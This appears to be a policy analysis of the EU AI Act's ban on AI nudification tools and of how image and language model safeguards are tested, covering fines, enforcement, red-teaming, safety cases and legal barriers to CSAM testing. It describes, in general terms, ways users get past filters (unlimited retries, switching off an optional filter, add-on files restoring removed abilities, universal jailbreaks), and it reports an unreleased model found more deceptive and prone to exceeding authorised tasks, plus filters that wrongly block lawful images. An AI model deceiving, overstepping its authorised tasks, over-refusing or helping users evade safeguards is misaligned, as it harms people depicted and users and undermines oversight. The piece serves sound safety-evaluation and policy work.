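| Notice and action (responding to reports) | The provider can block the misuse for everyone | The provider can improve only the next version |

Recital 12 also gives the fullest explanation of "reasonable and adequate". Measures must be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited output. The provider must account for foreseeable ways to get around them without significant technical modification.

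The word "demonstrably" probably matters most in practice, because a provider that has never measured its filter will struggle to defend it. The standard will also rise, because it is tied to the state of the art. Stable Diffusion's original filter might have passed in 2022 but would look weak beside OpenAI's reasoning monitor.

Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" prohibited output, whereas under the recital a sufficient reduction is enough, and neither gives a rate. In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5, the safeguards missed roughly 0.6% of attempts at sexual images. If one request in 100,000 were for a non-consensual intimate image, OpenAI's volume of 4 billion images a week would include 40,000 such requests, and a 0.6% failure rate would let 240 images through every week. That is a large reduction, but the people depicted could reasonably dispute that the safeguards reliably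 prevent such images.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban began to apply, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. They explain how the ban works and supplement the Commission's existing guidelines on prohibited practices. Anyone can comment until 8 January 2027, so the Commission's reading of "reasonable and adequate" may still change, and the final guidelines will not bind the courts.

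### The test applied to three products

#### A nudification app

A hypothetical app advertises that it can undress anyone in a photograph. Its terms forbid using it without the person's consent, and users must tick a box saying they have that consent.

This app is the easiest of the three products to judge, and it would almost certainly be illegal. Its advertising shows its purpose, and the owner's best defence is that it is meant only for making consensual pictures. But for systems intended to make intimate images, recital 12 calls for a way to reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted, and a ticked box records only what the user claims.

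It is less clear what would make such an app legal. The owner could check the depicted person's identity, compare their face with the photograph and ask them to approve each picture. The recital seems to allow this but does not specify how strong the proof has to be. These checks would also require the app to collect identity documents alongside nude images, which creates a serious privacy risk.

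#### A hosted general generator with filters

The second product generates images of all kinds on its company's own computers. The company filters requests and images, keeps records, and closes the accounts of people who misuse the product.

A general-purpose image generator is not built to make nudes, but somebody will certainly try, so misuse is foreseeable. Whether a ban applies therefore depends on the generator's safeguards. In *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, Köver (2026) cites the blocks that OpenAI and Google place on such requests as examples of existing safeguards, but notes that people can get around them. A single success by a skilled attacker should not make a generator illegal. But if the method spread and the company left it working for months, the company would have failed to correct reported misuse.

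Providers and regulators could disagree about what "reproducible" means. If a filter fails at random about once in 500 attempts, a user who keeps trying will eventually get a picture it should have blocked, but cannot predict which attempt will succeed. A provider could argue that this failure is not reproducible, and a regulator could answer that a user can make 500 attempts in an afternoon. The regulator has the better argument if the generator allows unlimited retries, which the provider could prevent at little expense by capping retries or suspending the account.

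#### An open-weight generator with an optional filter

The third developer publishes a generator's weights with a program for running it. The program includes a good output filter that users can switch off in the settings.

Changing a setting is hardly a "significant technical modification", so the developer probably breaks the ban if the generator readily undresses people once the filter is off. An open-source licence does not change this, because the AI Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover anything that falls under Article 5.

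The answer changes if the developer has also removed the ability from the weights, for example by cleaning the training data. A user would then have to fine-tune the model to restore it, which looks much more like a significant modification. But users without the skill to do this could download small add-on files that somebody else had already trained from sites such as Civitai, and installing one may take a minute. The regulation does not specify whether the effort that counts is the user's or that of the person who trained the add-on.

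A developer might also publish the weights alone, without a program, and argue that it has not released an AI system. Article 5's prohibitions apply to AI systems, and under the AI Act a model is a component that needs something more, such as a user interface, to become a system. Recital 12 mentions open-source releases as one way to distribute a system, which suggests that lawmakers did not mean to exclude them, but it does not directly address whether weights alone count as a system.

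When someone misuses a system by getting around a safeguard, the provider only has to take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released and distributed the system. An open-weight developer might therefore only have to correct the next version, warn users and ask hosting sites to remove modified copies.

There is no such explicit allowance for prevention before release. A developer may find that no reasonable safeguard for its open-weight generator is adequate, and that any adequate one would require hosting the generator. Read literally, Article 5 then prohibits the release, because the generator lacks safeguards that are both reasonable and adequate. A more lenient reading would require only the best safeguards possible under open release. For open-weight developers, the choice between these readings may be the most important issue for the guidelines to settle.

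### Objections to the ban

Köver reports that AlgorithmWatch, a civil society organisation, warns against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others. It fears this would paralyse independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it.

This objection is fair against unlimited liability, but the ban makes developers responsible only for foreseeable output that people can obtain without significant modification. By 2026, nobody who publishes an image generator can call nudification unforeseeable. The objection is stronger for small developers who cannot afford thorough testing, especially while the meaning of "adequate" is unsettled. Some may stop publishing image generators that would have been lawful.

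According to Köver, the new rules account for this by treating a deliberately altered model as a new product for which the person who altered it is liable. The recitals on the ban contain no such rule. The AI Act's general definitions may often lead to a similar result, since someone who removes the safeguards and offers the altered system under their own name becomes its provider. But this does not excuse a developer whose original safeguards were inadequate.

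Free expression is the other main concern. Lawmakers accept in recital 14 that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. They justify the interference by the rights the ban protects and by its limits. The ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, allows consensual images, and requires only reasonable and adequate measures from providers of general tools. In recital 11, lawmakers describe non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence, in particular against women, and note that these systems enable abuse at scale.

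The justification for banning the images themselves is strong, because someone who wants to mock a politician can use a cartoon or a realistic picture that does not undress them. The filters are a bigger problem for lawful speech. Under this ban, a company risks a huge fine for missing a prohibited picture but no penalty for blocking a permitted one. The recital is meant to protect mammograms, virtual clothes fitting and artistic nudes, but a cautious provider may block all nudity, as OpenAI largely did with GPT-4o. A limit on wrongful refusals, like the one in China's chatbot standard, would reduce the incentive to block lawful images.

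Other critics want the ban to go further. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with fake pornography. Some of the 50 may have been counted only because of search results for material that no longer existed or never had. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online.

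Another 22 appeared on what the researchers call gateway sites, whose pages show a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudification tool. These pages do not generate anything, so the ban on AI systems may not cover them. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models. They also want app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. The Civitai case suggests that such checks could work but could also lead to the removal of a lot of lawful material.

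### Fines and regulators

The maximum fine for most companies is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €700 million. A small nudification site with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000, which it might recover in under a month of sales. Fines therefore give large general providers a strong reason to comply, but a business built on nudification may treat them as a business expense.

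For such a business, removal from the market matters more than a fine. EU product rules, which also apply to AI systems, let national authorities order a seller to withdraw an illegal product. As a last resort against a serious risk, they can order restrictions on access to a website. This could work against an owner abroad who ignores fines, though the site can return under another name.

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both. That should include Grok. A national authority would normally supervise a nudification site that runs another company's model.

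Those authorities are new to the job. Germany's Federal Network Agency took on the role in the summer and, according to a press report that Köver cites, received more than 40 new posts for it. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) notes that Ireland's AI Office was five months old when the ban took effect. Ireland matters more than its size suggests because Google and Meta have their European headquarters there.

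People and organisations, including victims, can complain to the authorities or go to court without waiting for a regulator to find the tool. The AI Office has an online form for complaints about the systems it supervises.

On the first day, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudification apps from spreading. If these companies stopped listing and advertising these apps, many casual users would probably never find one.

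### The sites still online

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), an article in Indicator, reported that nine of the ten most visited nudification websites were still reachable from Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. The websites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. NewsIreland.EU credits the same finding to research that Green members of the European Parliament commissioned from Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank. Benjamin Shultz worked on the Indicator article and has written for the think tank, so the two reports are probably not independent.

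The tenth site, which was subject to Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. Lena Schilling, a Green member who has herself been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". Her warning is fair, but it was too early to conclude that the ban was unenforced, because no authority could have finished a case by the first morning. However, the sites had had more than four months since July to prepare.

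Indicator also tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture to avoid using a real person's photograph. None rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began undressing the figure without requiring payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main safeguards appeared to be checkboxes and warnings about consent.

If a site objected that generating a nude version of the picture was lawful because the person in it wasn't real, it would have to show that it can tell invented people from real ones and would have refused a photograph of a real person. Mantzarlis argues that regulators need either full access to how the sites process pictures or a protected way to test the sites with real photographs donated for the purpose.

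The sites also relied on services from Cloudflare and Google, and at least two sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Meta had carried advertisements for the platform behind one of them. A regulator that cannot find a site's owner can still approach its web host or the company that carries its advertisements. If the label is accurate, Alibaba has much less control over the sites than those companies do.

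### Minnesota and the UK

Minnesota has also banned nudification tools, with penalties of up to $500,000. A fixed amount can be tougher on a small company than the EU's percentage. A single maximum penalty in Minnesota would be at least about three times the EU's limit for the site with a turnover of €2 million, but trivial for a company the size of xAI unless the state could impose it many times.

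xAI has challenged the law under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Reports conflict on whether Minnesota can enforce it in the meantime: a judge refused to grant a restraining order, yet enforcement was reportedly on hold in October. Both could be true. A restraining order is a short emergency measure, and a court that refuses one can still grant a longer injunction later, or the state can agree to wait.

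American courts demand a stronger justification than European ones when a law restricts speech because of its content. Minnesota's supreme court accepted such a justification in 2020, when it upheld a state law against sharing private sexual images without consent. That law punished people who spread an image of a real victim. A ban on image generators without safeguards applies before anyone has made an image and can also affect lawful uses, so it is harder to defend, especially if it could make a company with good filters liable for a rare failure.

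The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, included an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce CSAM, punishable by up to five years in prison. In December 2025, the government said it would also ban nudification tools. Prison is a stronger deterrent than a fine for an owner within reach of the British police. But an offence limited to tools made or adapted for abuse resembles only the first of the EU's two cases. It would cover a model trained to make CSAM, but not a general image generator whose developer had neglected to add a filter.

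## Testing whether the safeguards work

The EU's ban calls for safeguards that demonstrably prevent abuse or sufficiently reduce it, and a provider can show this only by testing them. But developers and governments have not settled how to test them. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models. Testing is hardest for CSAM, because producing it is a crime even for someone checking a filter.

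### What a sound test needs

Testing a safeguard requires a written claim that could turn out to be false. "Our filter blocks harmful content" is too vague. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a developer starts by turning each usage rule into a requirement. For example, a rule that users may not carry out malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from using the model to do so. The developer should also state which attackers the safeguards are meant to stop, because a filter designed to stop a curious teenager has not failed if a foreign intelligence service gets past it.

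The developer then lists its safeguards and gathers evidence that they meet the requirement. The institute recommends that outsiders collect some of this evidence or check what the developer has collected. The developer also plans regular retests and writes a justification for relying on the safeguards. It can publish this justification with sensitive details removed.

Much of the evidence comes from red teams, people who attack a system for its owner to find its weaknesses. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the US standards agency, recommends choosing testers who know the subject, are independent of the developer and have no reason to want the attack to fail. They should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. If they have less time or money than a real attacker, the developer can compensate by giving them extra access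 or splitting a difficult task into parts.

Testers often attempt a harmless stand-in for the real task. NIST advises that the stand-in be no harder than the task it represents, because otherwise testers might fail at the stand-in while an attacker succeeds at the real one.

A clean result also means little without the number of attempts. If a safeguard fails at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent attempts is

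(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a safeguard fails on 0.3% of attempts, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 attempts is about 5%. A thousand attempts without a failure is therefore decent evidence that the rate is below 0.3%, but it cannot rule out a rate of 0.1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attempts without a failure. This calculation also assumes that attackers choose prompts at random, but they learn from their failures and repeat whatever works. Persistent human testers are better at finding such weaknesses, so it is also useful to report how much effort they needed. For example, Anthropic's testers found one serious jailbreak in about 1,736 hours.

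The GovAI report recommends that developers publish false positive rates on harmless prompts and break results down by type of risk. An average can hide a weak spot, such as the high miss rate in the wrongdoing category of OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5. The report also recommends separate results for each major way of offering a model, because a company may use different safeguards on its own app, its API and a partner's cloud service.

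Developers should test their safeguards again after any change. NIST suggests that a developer who adds a safeguard in response to a risk consider repeating the red-team exercise with it in place. The new test should also check for wrongful blocks, because a fix can increase them, as Anthropic's fix did with Claude Fable 5.

### From hours of effort to an estimate of risk

A developer who knows that testers needed 50 hours to defeat a safeguard still has to decide whether to release the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could use such a test result to make that decision. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one covers misuse of a hosted assistant by novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000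 to spend.

Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps toward a large-scale harm. Testers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards). This produces a curve for each tester, showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given number of hours. Banning testers' accounts would interrupt the exercise, so the developer only tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time needed to get a new account, which a separate team measures.

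It matters a lot how the time needed to bypass the safeguards grows with the number of questions. Suppose a novice would need ten hours to research each question without the model, and one hour with an unprotected version. If getting each answer past the safeguards takes 20 hours, research without the model is faster. But if the novice can find a universal jailbreak in 200 hours, the effort is worthwhile for a long project. Ten answers would save only 90 hours of research, less than the jailbreak took to find, while 100 answers would save 900.

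The developer then estimates how much risk the model adds. In simplified form,

added risk = *N* × *H* × Σ *w*(*t*) [*p*ₛ(*t*) − *p*₀(*t*)]

Here *N* is the number of people who try in a year, *H* is the harm if one of them succeeds, and *w*(*t*) is the share who give up after time *t*. Someone who spends time *t* has a chance *p*₀(*t*) of succeeding without the model and *p*ₛ(*t*) with the safeguarded model.

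Some invented numbers show how this works. Nine in ten people give up after a month and the rest persist for a year.

| | Chance after a month | Chance after a year | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Model without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 1.40% |
| Model with safeguards | 0.1% | 2% | 0.29% |

The safeguards reduce the amount the model adds to the average chance of success from 1.3 percentage points to 0.19, removing about 85% of the added risk. Whether the remaining 0.19 points are acceptable depends on *N*, *H* and the limit the developer set beforehand.

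This is clearly better than reporting hours alone, because the developer has to write down assumptions that others can dispute. But only some of the inputs come from tests. Estimates of how many people would try and how long they would persist depend heavily on expert judgement, and a small change in either could outweigh a large improvement in a filter. Official guidance on this step is still developing. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about evaluating uplift, the extra help that a model gives someone.

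### Why developers cannot test directly for CSAM

Testers can check safeguards against most harms by asking a model for prohibited content, but a successful attempt to elicit CSAM would itself produce illegal material. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says companies are legally blocked from testing whether a model can make CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or face significant legal risk if they try. It argues that developers therefore cannot identify when safeguards fail or verify that a fix works.

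The AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* notes that most companies have had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods" to test their safeguards. A developer might check separately whether an image generator can depict children and whether it can produce sexual content. If it cannot do one of these, it probably cannot combine them. If it can do both, the test gives almost no information about whether the safeguards prevent the combination. Most general image generators have to be able to draw children, so the test is reassuring mainly for models that cannot produce sexual images at all. It is least useful for models that allow adult nudity, where the risk is greater.

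Developers can test parts of the pipeline. They can run the request filter with the generator switched off, so that a missed request produces no picture. An organisation that may lawfully hold confirmed CSAM can help test an output classifier, though a new generator's pictures may differ from those in the organisation's collection. Neither test shows how the whole system responds to someone who keeps trying. Tech Coalition's industry guidance, *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, advises testers to stay within the law while imitating how offenders try to misuse a system, but these two aims conflict for CSAM.

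In the United States, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University has called for a safe harbour rule that would protect testers from prosecution. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports her argument that the law should encourage major companies to make their models as safe as possible because the models have tens of millions of daily users. In a later New York Times article, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she wrote that current laws do not adequately protect well-meaning testers or properly distinguish them from malicious users, and that this frightens companies away from testing.

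Pfefferkorn published that article on 12 January 2026, during the Grok scandal, and urged Congress to hold immediate hearings on what a safe harbour should cover, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*. Congress had not yet settled that question. NIST suggests that developers consider waiving their terms of service and legal liability for testers, but companies cannot exempt testers from criminal law.

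The case for a safe harbour is strong, but it would need conditions so that offenders couldn't claim to have been testing. It would also not have prevented most of the images Grok produced, which were mainly of adults. xAI could have discovered the problem lawfully by prompting Grok to undress a consenting adult in a photograph. Because nobody can give that consent for a child, testing for CSAM needs a special rule that most nudification tests don't.

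### The UK's authorised testers

The UK has chosen to approve testers in advance. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a minister create a legal defence for people authorised to test whether a technology can make prohibited material, or whether somebody has built or adapted it to do so. The defence can cover offences involving CSAM, extreme pornography and intimate images of adults, so one authorised tester could test for all three.

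The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. Officials could also be authorised to test. The AI Security Institute expects only a small number of organisations to qualify.

The Act leaves most of the conditions to regulations. The regulations can let the minister vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation and charge fees to cover the government's costs. They can also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The government said it would bring together experts in AI and child safety to help design rules that protect sensitive data, prevent illegal images from leaking and support the researchers who have to look at them.

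The minister's power to make the regulations took effect on 29 June 2026, but it protects no one until the minister makes them and Parliament approves them. The minister appears to have made none by early December 2026, so a British developer that produced CSAM while testing its own model probably could not yet rely on this defence.

Advance approval gives the government much more control than a general safe harbour would, and should make it harder for offenders to pose as testers. But it may exclude small developers and independent researchers, including many who work on open-weight image generators. The scheme also permits testing without requiring it. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the reform but said testing should be mandatory. A requirement would reach the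 developers most likely to neglect their safeguards, who have little reason to volunteer. However, it would be hard to justify while most of the companies it covered were still barred from testing directly.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders also need more than a public account to test a hosted model properly, because with only that they may not learn which filter blocked a request or how the model behaves without its filters. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside assessors much closer access. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes Anthropic's arrangement, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's.

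| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Assessors publish independently |
| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

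METR's access at Anthropic looks broader, since staff with employee-like access can follow up on unexpected findings. OpenAI's arrangement uses four groups with different methods, so it relies less on one organisation's judgement and the groups are less likely to all overlook the same problem. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

Redactions are reasonable if they protect trade secrets or keep an attack method from spreading, but readers cannot tell what a company has removed. METR dealt with this sensibly in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI by stating in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to the report's conclusions. Delays can do more damage than redactions. If an assessor's findings appear a month after a model's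 release, early customers have only the company's account to rely on.

Assessors can also have close access without testing the misuse filters. METR's exercise in early 2026 concerned misalignment, the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR (2026) also reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, on the dangers of a model automating research and development. METR published both the original and updated versions of its review and explained how they differed, which is good practice. But neither misalignment nor automated research has much to do with whether a classifier blocks a request for a weapon or a fake nude. Outsiders need to check what the assessors agreed to examine before treating an assessment as evidence that a filter works.

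Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. METR's staff have similar daily access, but they work by agreement with the company, whereas bank examiners have legal authority. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* identified gaps in the UK's approach, including independent verification of safety claims and legal powers to access models.

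Even a government institute can need permission to test a model before release. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute before releasing them. It reversed that request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Developers can now share models early without defying the administration, but the reversal doesn't require them to.

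### GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer's own tests can stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

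These tests measured the model's own conduct, so they do not show how well OpenAI's filters would have stopped a malicious user, though they do show that the company was willing to act on a bad result. A failure that makes a developer give up a product launch is also more credible than a pass, because the developer had every reason to prefer a pass.

Outsiders could verify much less than that. They could see that GPT-6.1 did not come out in October and that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. They could not check how far GPT-6.1 had fallen short, or whether the successor was better because OpenAI had fixed the problem or because it had trained the successor on similar tests. OpenAI announced its agreements with the four assessors about seven weeks after news of the decision. Assessors who can see both sets of results could answer such questions next time, if the questions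 fall within their scope.

### What a pass leaves open

A test measures how well a safeguard resists the attacks known at the time. After release, many more people try to defeat it, and they share what they find. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the hypothetical developer therefore keeps testing after launch, watches social media and black markets for new jailbreaks, and restricts access if the estimated risk approaches the limit. They assume that the developer needs up to a month to respond, so it has to forecast the risk a month ahead to act before the risk crosses the limit.

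NIST recommends considering a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the most risk a developer will accept, with a larger margin for harms that are more severe or less certain. The risk may rise after testing if someone finds a better attack or connects the model to tools the testers never tried.

Tests of open-weight models also have to include altered copies, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did. NIST suggests finding the minimum level of access testers need to defeat the safeguards, from an ordinary API to the weights. If they succeed only with the weights, the developer has a good reason to host the model instead of releasing the weights.

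Even a thorough test of this kind covers only the alterations the testers tried. The AI Security Institute warns that checking base models before release cannot fully prevent their misuse to make CSAM. It also warns that offenders will keep trying to misuse models after release, particularly open-weight models that they can run on their own computers. Developers can still use the results of retesting an open-weight model to decide what to change in the next version, and hosting sites can use them to identify dangerous modifications.
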